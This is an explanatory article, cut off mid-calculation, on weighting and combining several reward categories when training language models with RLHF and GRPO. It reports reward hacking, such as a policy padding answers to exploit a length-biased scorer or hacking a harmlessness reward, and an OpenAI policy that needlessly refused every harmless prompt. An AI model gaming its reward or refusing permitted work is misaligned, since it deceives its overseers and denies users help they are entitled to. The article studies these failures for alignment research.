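# Combining and weighting several preference categories in reinforcement learning for language models

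## What it means to weight preference categories

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Most developers want several qualities from the same model, such as safety, helpfulness and a certain style, or correct answers that are also short. Each quality with its own score is a preference category (many papers call it an "objective" or "reward dimension"), and its score is the category reward. Weighting the categories means deciding how much each one counts in the single signal that drives the update.

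An invented example shows why a single signal is needed. A user writes that their prescribed sleeping tablets have stopped working and asks whether to take a double dose tonight. Response A explains the usual dose range, how a double dose would likely affect the next morning, and the danger of adding alcohol. Response B only tells the user to keep to the prescribed dose and phone a pharmacist. A helpfulness scorer gives A 0.9 and B 0.4, while a safety scorer gives A 0.3 and B 0.9.

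Training for helpfulness should make response A more likely, while training for safety should make B more likely. The policy, as the model under training is usually called, cannot do both, because it assigns probabilities to responses, and raising A's probability relative to B's lowers B's relative to A's. Adding the two scores does not avoid the choice between them. The totals are 1.2 for A and 1.3 for B, which favours B, but a plain sum gives helpfulness and safety equal weight without any argument for doing so.

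### From comparisons to an updated policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the language model against the reward model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method became the standard, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

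The reward model starts from comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt $x$ and pick the better one. The reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, then learns scores $r$ that predict those choices under the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 1 between two scores means that people should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected pairs. This formula depends only on gaps, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing and the zero point has no meaning. The size of a gap reflects how consistently people chose one response over the other, not how much the difference matters to the developer. A reward model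 for style and a reward model for safety can give the same gap of 2 on questions of very unequal importance, so the weights have to account for importance.

Human comparisons are one of several sources of scores. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer and return 1 or 0. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Once responses can be scored, the policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the scorer rates them, and the update adjusts the policy's parameters. Lambert points out that this is far from textbook reinforcement learning, where an agent takes many actions in a changing environment. Here the prompt is the whole situation, the complete response counts as one action, and the reward arrives once, at the end. Each category therefore usually contributes one number per response, so combining them looks like simple arithmetic.

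Developers add one more term. A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that drifts far from its starting point can reach responses on which the stand-in is badly wrong. The usual objective therefore subtracts a policy KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

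The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the policy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to raise the reward.

### The weighted sum and the policy it leads to

With $K$ categories, the simplest way to get one reward is to multiply each category reward by a weight and add:

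$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,r_k(x,y)$$

*Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical approach, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The $w_k$ are nominal weights, the numbers a developer specifies. $R$ then replaces $r$ in the objective above, and nothing else changes.

In the sleeping-tablet case, equal weights of 0.5 give A a score of 0.60 and B 0.65. Weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety give A 0.72 and B 0.55. A scores higher than B once the weight on helpfulness exceeds 6/11, or about 0.55. A weighted sum also lets a gain in one category offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. At 0.7 and 0.3, a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness offsets a loss of about 0.23 in safety, however unsafe the response already is. A weighted sum alone will therefore not let safety act as a veto.

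For fixed weights, the objective has an exact solution. *EXACT* (2026) derives it by treating the probability of each response as a free variable, with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$R(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi$ leaves the reference probability, times $\exp(R/\beta)$, times a factor that is the same for every response. Since the probabilities have to sum to one, that factor must be $1/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$ over all responses. Hence

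$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The penalty makes the objective strictly concave for any positive $\beta$, so the optimal policy is unique. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes the formula as a form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the role of the likelihood. The paper also notes that it holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check.

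Putting the weighted sum into the exponent turns it into a product of one factor per category, $\exp(w_k r_k/\beta)$. The weights and $\beta$ appear only as the ratios $w_k/\beta$. Doubling every weight therefore has exactly the effect of halving $\beta$, because $2R/\beta = R/(\beta/2)$. Suppose A and B are the only two possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of one half:

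| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | β | R(A) − R(B) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 85% |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 97% |

Making the weights sum to one removes this redundancy. The weights then set only the balance between categories, and $\beta$ alone sets how strongly training moves the policy away from the reference model. The table also shows that the best policy under this objective does not always give the top-ranked response. With equal weights, it still produces A 38% of the time because B's lead is small relative to $\beta$.

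All of this describes the ideal objective, which training algorithms only approximate. The Bayesian paper says this of the two most common algorithms, and the rule about doubling the weights does not hold for one of them.

### GRPO with a single reward

Most of the recent work on combining rewards starts from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning and later used it to train its R1 reasoning model. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward a partly written response will earn, then compares each response's reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt.

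With one reward, a GRPO update runs as follows.

1. The current policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and the scorer gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, so that better-than-average responses come out positive and the rest negative.
3. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the advantage, $A_i=(r_i-\text{mean})/\text{std}$. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the reward part of the update.
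4. It raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of responses with negative ones, within limits that a clipping rule sets.

If four responses have rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token (a word fragment) in a response has that response's advantage.

The clipping rule works on the ratio $\rho_i$ between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that wrote it. The objective for the group is

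$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{clip}$ holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Implementations usually compute the ratio token by token. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a response with a positive advantage stops receiving reinforcement once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a response with a negative advantage stops receiving suppression once its ratio falls below 0.8. In every other case the reward term exerts its full pull, including the case where a bad response has accidentally become more likely. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first gradient step on a batch, so clipping matters only when the developer takes several steps on the same responses. Lambert gives one to four as common practice.

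Because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, shifting or rescaling the rewards does not change the advantages, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* Doubling the four rewards above to 1.6, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.8 still gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Doubling every weight in a GRPO run therefore changes nothing, whereas halving $\beta$ still halves the penalty. Only the ratios between the weights matter, and even these may not have the intended effect, because each category's scale affects how much it contributes to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that the advantages depend on whether rewards are summed before or after they are normalised.

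Groups of two show how much information the division can discard. Vojnovic and Yun note that the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whatever the margin. With equal weights, B beats A by 0.05. At 0.7 and 0.3, A beats B by 0.17. The size of the update is the same in both cases and only its direction changes. (Papers differ on whether the standard deviation divides by $G$ or $G-1$. The GDPO paper's worked examples follow the second convention and give ±0.71 for a pair.)

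Vojnovic and Yun also derive the policy that GRPO converges to, ignoring clipping. This policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the response's expected advantage, but the factor is not the exponential in the closed-form solution. They attribute the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation and to its KL estimate, whose gradient at that point matches that of the divergence taken in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. Removing both features restores the RLHF form. The closed-form policy therefore describes the optimum of a weighted objective better than it predicts the result of a particular GRPO run.

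Some later variants drop the division by the standard deviation because, as Lambert explains, it gives more weight to prompts on which the responses score nearly alike. With eight responses marked right or wrong, a lone correct one gets an advantage of 2.65, while each correct one gets 1 if half the group is correct. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, only subtracts the mean, which changes these advantages to 0.875 and 0.5. The lone success still counts for more, but by a smaller margin. Lambert sees this as a drawback, since rare successes on hard prompts may be what the policy needs to learn from.

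### What counts as a good trade-off

When two categories conflict, no single policy is best, but some policies are plainly worse than others. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use the standard definition. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good in every category and better in at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that nothing achievable dominates, so that improving one category means giving up some of another. Take four trained policies with these average scores:

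| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | No, X dominates it |

Someone who cares only about these two categories has no reason to choose Z. The front doesn't rank W, X and Y, so the choice among them depends on the weights. However, no pair of weights in a weighted sum ever selects X, though a developer might well think it the most sensible of the four. At equal weights, W and Y both total 0.55 and X totals 0.50. Extra weight on helpfulness puts W further ahead of X, and extra weight on safety does the same for Y. Lu and colleagues give the general result that fixed linear weights can reach the parts of a front that bulge outwards but not those that curve inwards.

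It is less clear how much this limits language-model training. A policy that answered like W half the time and like Y the other half would average 0.55 on both categories and dominate X, so the inward curve disappears if all such mixtures are allowed. Developers may not want to release such a model, since each user would get one extreme or the other. Lu and colleagues base their argument on the policies that training actually reaches, because a network's average rewards are far from linear in its parameters. Their concern seems right, but we can't tell from the geometry alone how large the loss is in a given run.

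### When the score rises and the quality does not

The scores in such a table are only as reliable as the scorers that produce them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines it slightly more narrowly as behaviour that maximises the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) identifies two common weaknesses that allow it. An automatic check may test only the final answer, so a response with unsound reasoning can still receive the full score. Or a reward model may have learned to favour features such as length or text style that were only correlated with human approval in its training data.

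Suppose the helpfulness scorer favors long answers. If the policy pads its responses, its helpfulness score might rise from 0.6 to 0.8 without any benefit to readers. This is reward hacking, and it raises the weighted total. Moving from policy Y to policy W, by contrast, reduces safety but makes responses more helpful, which may be the tradeoff the weights were set to produce. Distinguishing the two cases requires a measure of quality other than the training reward.

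Even if both category scores were perfect, the weighted sum $R$ would still be a proxy for the developer's overall judgement. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, response A scores well above response B on the sleeping-tablet question. If the developer reads both responses and would rather have the model give B, the weights are wrong, and better scorers will not fix the problem.

There are theoretical reasons to expect some gap to remain. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is safe from hacking only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. This summary omits one exception, a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, but no developer can count on having one. The theorem also concerns only whether an exploit exists, not whether training will find it.

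The KL penalty is the standard way to keep the policy close to the reference model, but it may be weak in GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun analyzed questions with two possible answers. They suggest that with a practical penalty coefficient, such as the 0.04 they report as the default in a widely used Hugging Face training library, the final policy may mostly reflect the reward and only slightly the reference model. If so, the penalty does little to keep errors in the scores or category weights from affecting the policy.

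### Three decisions behind one number

Turning what a developer wants into the number used in the training update takes three separate decisions, and papers on the subject often change only one of them.

One decision is how to score a category. The score can come from a reward model fitted to comparisons, a rule, or another language model acting as judge, and its scale also has to be chosen. In the running example, these choices gave response A its scores of 0.9 and 0.3.

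Developers also have to choose how to merge the scores. They can add the weighted category rewards and compute the advantage from the total, or standardise each category's rewards within each group of responses before adding them, as in the GDPO method of Liu and colleagues. They can also give one reward only when another passes a threshold.

A developer may fix the weights in advance, a rule may shift them during training, as in the approach of Lu and colleagues, or a model may learn them. The *Preference Orchestrator* method trains a small network that outputs a set of weights for each prompt. Other methods learn the weights under a separate KL penalty, which keeps them close to values chosen beforehand.

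Mistakes in different decisions can have the same effect on a trained policy. A policy may neglect safety because the safety weight is too low, which is the most obvious explanation. It would also neglect safety, at any weight, if the safety scorer gave every response the same 0.9. The merging step could cause the same neglect by letting widely varying helpfulness scores swamp small differences in safety.

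## Scoring each category separately

A developer could avoid separate scores by training a single reward model on a dataset that contains both safety and helpfulness comparisons. The model outputs one number, so there are no weights to choose. The trade-off between the categories depends instead on the make-up of the dataset.

### What a pooled reward model hides

Suppose that, for the sleeping-tablet question, annotators judging helpfulness always pick response A and annotators judging safety always pick response B. A Bradley–Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer one response, can only fit the overall share of choices. If 70% of the comparisons are about helpfulness, A wins 70% of them, and the fitted gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$ in A's favour. At 50% the gap is zero, and at 30% it is 0.85 in B's favour. The data mix therefore determines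 how much each category counts, and changing it means retraining the reward model. The developer also can't tell from the single score whether a response lost points for being unsafe or for being unhelpful.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, report that an Anthropic team trained one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data in 2022. The policy learned to hack the harmlessness part of the reward, so the team raised the share of helpfulness data.

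*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) reports a more extreme case from OpenAI. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward-model data, yet after the first reinforcement-learning run the policy refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. Only a third of the examples for harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad response, so the safety data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The team fixed this by including a refusal among the bad responses for every harmless prompt.

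Some researchers now optimise the weighting of training data, including data for reward models. *A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem with several objectives, such as helpfulness and toxicity.

One advantage of pooling is that annotators who give an overall preference can weigh safety against helpfulness case by case, which a fixed set of weights does not allow. But the developer is then left with the annotators' trade-off and needs new data to change it.

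### Separate reward models and shared ones

The direct alternative is to collect comparisons and fit a reward model for each category. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did this with two Anthropic datasets, one with 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and the other with 42,000 on harmlessness. A developer can then replace the harmlessness model without changing the helpfulness model, but must run an extra model on every sampled response.

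Sharing one language model across the categories, with a small output layer called a head for each score, takes less compute than using a separate model for each. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this design in ArmoRM, which has 19 heads for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. The heads are trained on absolute ratings because comparisons discard information. A pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. A second small network takes the prompt as input and outputs weights for the 19 scores, so safety can count heavily on a risky prompt and hardly at all on a maths problem.

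ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model whose network it reuses scored 83.6. On the safety part of the test, ArmoRM scored 92.2 and the Bradley–Terry model scored 87.8. But RewardBench tests only the merged score, so a good result doesn't show that each head measures what its name suggests.

Later designs train the heads and the overall score together. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a model with a Bradley–Terry head and several rating heads on the same network. According to the paper, each kind of head improves the other, and a 7-billion-parameter model of this type beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline using the same rating data.

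Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, compared three designs for a model that answers questions about images. The single-head design predicts only an overall score. The sequential design trains helpfulness and harmlessness heads, freezes them, and then trains a small network to merge their outputs. The parallel design trains the two heads and the overall score at the same time. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model picked the response with the better label:

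| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall score | Overall score, widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | – | – | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| Sequential | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| Parallel | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% | 98.7% |

The first three columns cover pairs whose labels differ by at least 2 points, and the last covers pairs that differ by at least 4. The parallel design beats the sequential one by 2 points on helpfulness, about 5 on harmlessness, and nearly 11 on the overall score. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better merging, and a smaller part from better scoring of each category. Wen and colleagues also prove that joint training lowers the expected error, because related categories carry information about each other.

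These accuracies probably overstate performance. GPT-4o supplied the category scores and weights for both the training data and the validation set, so 96.3% measures agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people. The test also leaves out close pairs, where a reward model is most likely to make mistakes.

### Rules and judge models

Rules are the simplest scorers. They take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they work only for things a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or the output has the right format.

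Mu and colleagues extended rules to safety by having a language model do the checking. They broke OpenAI's example policy into yes-or-no statements called propositions, such as whether a response contains a short apology or criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true, and the rule-based reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities. The method adds that sum to the score of a reward model trained only for helpfulness:

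$$R_{\text{tot}}=R_{\text{rm}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to synthetic responses that the policy ranks. For a prompt that the model should refuse, a brief and polite refusal ranks first and disallowed content ranks last. For each pair in which response $a$ ranks above response $b$, the fitting procedure minimises

$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(b)-R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big)$$

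This loss reaches zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Each type of prompt has only about 20 weights, so fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled just 518 responses, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions.

The researchers then compared three large policies in a blind evaluation:

| Safety training | Responses free of disallowed content | Harmless prompts answered |
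|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the rules produced a somewhat less safe model than training with human data, but it avoided most of the needless refusals. However, the evaluators were members of the research team, and only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal, which is a small sample for comparing safety. The method also needs a capable grader. Accuracy on the propositions was 93.6% with the largest grader and 43.8% with the smallest.

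Mu and colleagues expect rules to work less well for subjective qualities, such as whether an essay is good. For these, the developer can write a rubric that describes what each score means and have a language model, called a judge model, apply it. The judge model can return a score for each criterion or weigh all the criteria itself and return one number.

*SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested separate scores for each criterion against a single judge score on everyday chat prompts, with eight criteria including instruction-following, correctness and fluency. With Qwen2.5-7B, training with separate scores gave an average of 48.5 over seven benchmarks, and training with a single score gave 45.6, which is below the 46.1 of the model before training. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were closer, at 62.2 and 61.7, and the single score did slightly better on one writing benchmark and one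 chat benchmark. This is modest evidence for separate scores, and none of the seven benchmarks measures safety. The paper also lists the judge's speed as a limitation, because training has to wait for the judge's scores.

### Why raw scores cannot simply be added

These scorers use different scales. A rule gives 0 or 1, and a rubric might run from 1 to 10. A Bradley–Terry model's scores are unbounded, and their arbitrary zero point can differ between prompts because training compares only responses to the same prompt.

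Suppose a rule scores safety, a judge scores helpfulness from 1 to 10, and a Bradley–Terry model scores style. The developer gives each category a weight of one third:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Style | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 7 | −2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Response C scores 1 higher than D on both safety and helpfulness, but D wins because it scores 5 higher on style. The nominal weights are equal, but style has a much larger effective weight, meaning its actual influence on the update. For safety alone to offset the style gap, it would need five times the weight of style.

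Differences of this size occur in practice. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying reward models, reports typical gaps between better and worse responses of 4 to 10 units for a Skywork reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Part of this difference is probably just a convention. When ArmoRM's weighting network is trained, a scaling variable that starts at 100 multiplies the score, but the final output omits this factor. Omitting it doesn't change how ArmoRM ranks responses, but ArmoRM would have almost no influence in an equal-weight sum with the Skywork score.

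Mu and colleagues show what scale does to a trained policy. In one experiment they set the safety scores by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and in another they multiplied those scores by ten. The helpfulness reward model stayed the same. On a mid-sized policy, the larger scale had these effects:

- refusals in the desired style rose from 2.9% to 67.5%
- responses free of disallowed content rose from 96.2% to 98.6%
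- harmless prompts answered fell from 90.3% to 87.7%

(The paper's appendix appears to swap the column headings for the last two measures, so the figures here follow its text.) Fitting the weights to ranked responses avoids choosing the scale by hand, because the fit makes the safety terms just large enough to put the responses in the right order.

The most common remedy is to rescale the scores linearly. Before training ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues converted ratings of 0–4 and 1–10 to a 0–1 range and turned true-or-false safety labels into 1 and 0. Equal ranges don't guarantee equal influence. A judge that only gives 7, 8 or 9 out of 10 produces rescaled scores between 0.67 and 0.89, while a safety rule's scores span the full range from 0 to 1. Standardising the scores within each group of responses, as GDPO does, corrects for their actual spread.

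### A transformation that makes a sum act like "and"

Linear rescaling still lets a large gain in one category pay for a large loss in another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed a curved transformation that limits this. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. For a Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, and the transformed score is its logarithm:

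$$u=\log\sigma\big(r-r_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The logarithm comes from the closed-form solution of the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$. For this factor to be a power of the probability that the response is good, $R$ has to be the logarithm of that probability. Subtracting $r_{\text{ref}}$ also removes the arbitrary zero point for each prompt.

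The transformed score $u$ rises almost one for one with the raw score far below the reference and flattens out towards zero above it. If two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores with $\beta=1$ multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10, although a reader might barely notice the difference between them. Training on transformed scores multiplies those odds by 1.01.

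For several categories, the method adds the transformed scores. If the judgements are independent once the prompt and response are known, the probability that a response is good in every category is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues illustrate this with two responses, here called M and N:

| Response | Beats reference on helpfulness | Beats reference on harmlessness | Raw sum | Transformed sum |
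|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 90% | 90% | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | −0.11 − 0.11 = −0.21 |
| N | 45% | 99% | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 | −0.80 − 0.01 = −0.81 |

The raw sums tie, so training on them does not favour M, even though M does well on both categories. The transformed sums differ by 0.60, which multiplies M's odds relative to N's by $e^{0.60}\approx1.8$. This is also the ratio of the joint probabilities, 0.81 and 0.45.

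The formula comes close to making safety a veto. A response that matches the helpfulness reference scores $\log 0.5=-0.69$ on helpfulness, and this score can't rise above zero, so extra helpfulness adds less than 0.69. If the response is 5 units below the safety reference, it scores about $-5$ on safety, and being more helpful can't make up for that.

The reference levels, rather than explicit weights, set the balance between categories, because a category with an easy reference soon yields little more reward. In the experiment that combined the two categories through reinforcement learning, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's own responses.

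They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO and counted how often its responses beat the starting model's median on both categories, according to a larger reward model not used in the training. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores at every distance from the starting model. In separate runs that trained for harmlessness alone, the transformation also led to fewer stock phrases, such as advice to see a doctor. Both parts of the formula were needed in a test on helpfulness alone, where subtracting the reference by itself made no difference and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made results worse. The larger reward model learned from the same preference data as the scorers used in training, so it may share some of their errors.

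### Checks before training

Finding faults in the scores takes less compute before reinforcement learning than after it. The basic check is to measure accuracy on held-out comparisons for each category and type of prompt. Mu and colleagues count how often a reward ranks a flawed response above the ideal one. On prompts that called for refusal, their helpfulness model didn't separate perfect refusals, poor refusals and disallowed content at all, while the combined reward ranked them correctly. The same test on harmless prompts could have shown that one reward model favoured refusals, which the team discovered only after a full training run. An average can hide such a fault. For example, the Bradley–Terry model behind ArmoRM scored 99.4 on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs and 65.1 on the hard ones.

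Correlations between categories show whether the sum counts one quality twice. ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads, for instance, because people rated one dataset and GPT-4 rated another, so equal weights on all the heads would count helpfulness twice. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also found that most of their scores rose with verbosity, and corrected each one:

$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}$$

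ArmoRM subtracts $\lambda_i$ times the verbosity score from each category's score, with $\lambda_i$ chosen so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. With ordinary linear correlation, $\lambda_i$ would equal the correlation between the original score and verbosity, times the score's standard deviation divided by verbosity's. For example, a correlation of 0.6 and standard deviations of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.3 for verbosity give $\lambda=0.4$. ArmoRM uses rank correlation, which has no such simple formula. The correction can also penalize long answers that score well because the extra detail helps.

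A strong negative correlation between two categories is a sign that they will conflict, and the weights will determine the trade-off between them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues observed such a correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness in their starting model.

The last check is the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt. Zhi and colleagues measure it as the average distance from the group's mean. Scores of 4, 6, 8 and 10 have a mean of 7 and a spread of 2. Four scores of 8 have a spread of zero, which is called saturation, and the policy can then learn nothing from the category on that prompt, however accurate the scorer is. Zhi and colleagues measure the spread during training, but a developer can measure it beforehand on samples from the starting model.

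A wide spread in a category's scores may also be noise, especially with a judge model. Scoring the same response several times helps distinguish noise from real differences between responses. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o annotate every response five times and treated disagreement among the five annotations as a sign of uncertainty. If repeated scores for one response vary as much as scores for different responses, a higher weight on that category will mostly amplify the noise.

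## Turning several scores into one group-relative advantage

GRPO gives each response a single advantage, so the training code has to merge the category rewards before the update. A developer can add the weighted category rewards and standardise the total within the group, or standardise each category within the group and then add the weighted results. With the same scores and nominal weights, the update can make a response more likely under one order and less likely under the other.

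### What each order does to the weights

Let $r_{k,i}$ be the reward for response $i$ in category $k$. Within the group, the rewards in this category have mean $\bar r_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, so the standardised score is $z_{k,i}=(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)/\sigma_k$.

Sum-then-normalise starts from the weighted total $R_i=\sum_k w_k r_{k,i}$. The distance of this total from its group mean is

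$$R_i-\bar R=\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)=\sum_k w_k\sigma_k\,z_{k,i}$$

Dividing by $\sigma_R$, the standard deviation of the total, gives the advantage:

$$A_i=\sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\,z_{k,i}$$

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues prove this identity in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). The fraction is the category's effective weight. If two categories have equal nominal weights but one varies four times as much within the group, that category has four times the influence on the advantage.

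The denominator depends on every weight and on how the categories vary together:

$$\sigma_R^2=\sum_k\sum_l w_k\,w_l\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_l)$$

Raising the weight on safety therefore changes the effective weight on helpfulness too. Girgis and colleagues call this shared-denominator coupling and argue that it distorts the balance among the remaining categories. This can happen over a whole batch, because $\sigma_R$ changes by different amounts on different prompts, but not within one group, where $\sigma_R$ divides all of them equally.

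Normalise-then-sum standardises each category first and applies the weights afterwards:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,z_{k,i}=\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\,(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)$$

Each standardised score now has exactly its nominal weight, but the weight on the raw score depends on how much the scores in that category vary. The table also includes the Dr. GRPO variant, which only subtracts the mean.

| Method | Weight on the standardised score | Weight on the raw score |
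|---|---|---|
| Sum-then-normalise | $w_k\sigma_k/\sigma_R$ | $w_k/\sigma_R$ |
| Normalise-then-sum | $w_k$ | $w_k/\sigma_k$ |
| Sum and subtract the mean | $w_k\sigma_k$ | $w_k$ |

Sum-then-normalise keeps the trade-off between raw scores the same in every group. With weights of 1 and 1, a one-point gain in helpfulness always offsets a one-point loss in safety. Normalise-then-sum fixes the trade-off in standard deviations instead. With the same weights, a response one standard deviation above the group mean on helpfulness and one below it on safety gets a combined advantage of zero, however many points each standard deviation represents.

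### An unsafe response in a group of 16

Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to one prompt. A rule gives 15 of them a safety score of 1 and the other a 0. A judge model scores helpfulness from 1 to 10, and its scores for this group have a standard deviation of 2. The unsafe response is 2 points above the group's mean helpfulness score. Both nominal weights are 1, and all standard deviations are calculated with a divisor of $G$.

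| For the unsafe response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the group mean | +2 | 0 − 15/16 = −0.9375 |
| Standard deviation in the group | 2 | √(15/16 × 1/16) = 0.242 |
| Standardised score | +1.00 | −3.87 |

Normalise-then-sum adds the last row and gives an advantage of 1.00 − 3.87 = −2.87. The update makes the response less likely.

Sum-then-normalise works with the distance of the total from its mean, which is 2 − 0.9375 = 1.0625. It also needs the spread of the total, and therefore the covariance of the two scores. The helpfulness distances of the other 15 responses must add up to −2, and each of these responses is 1/16 above the mean on safety. The covariance is therefore

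$$\frac{1}{16}\left(2\times\left(-\frac{15}{16}\right)+(-2)\times\frac{1}{16}\right)=-0.125$$
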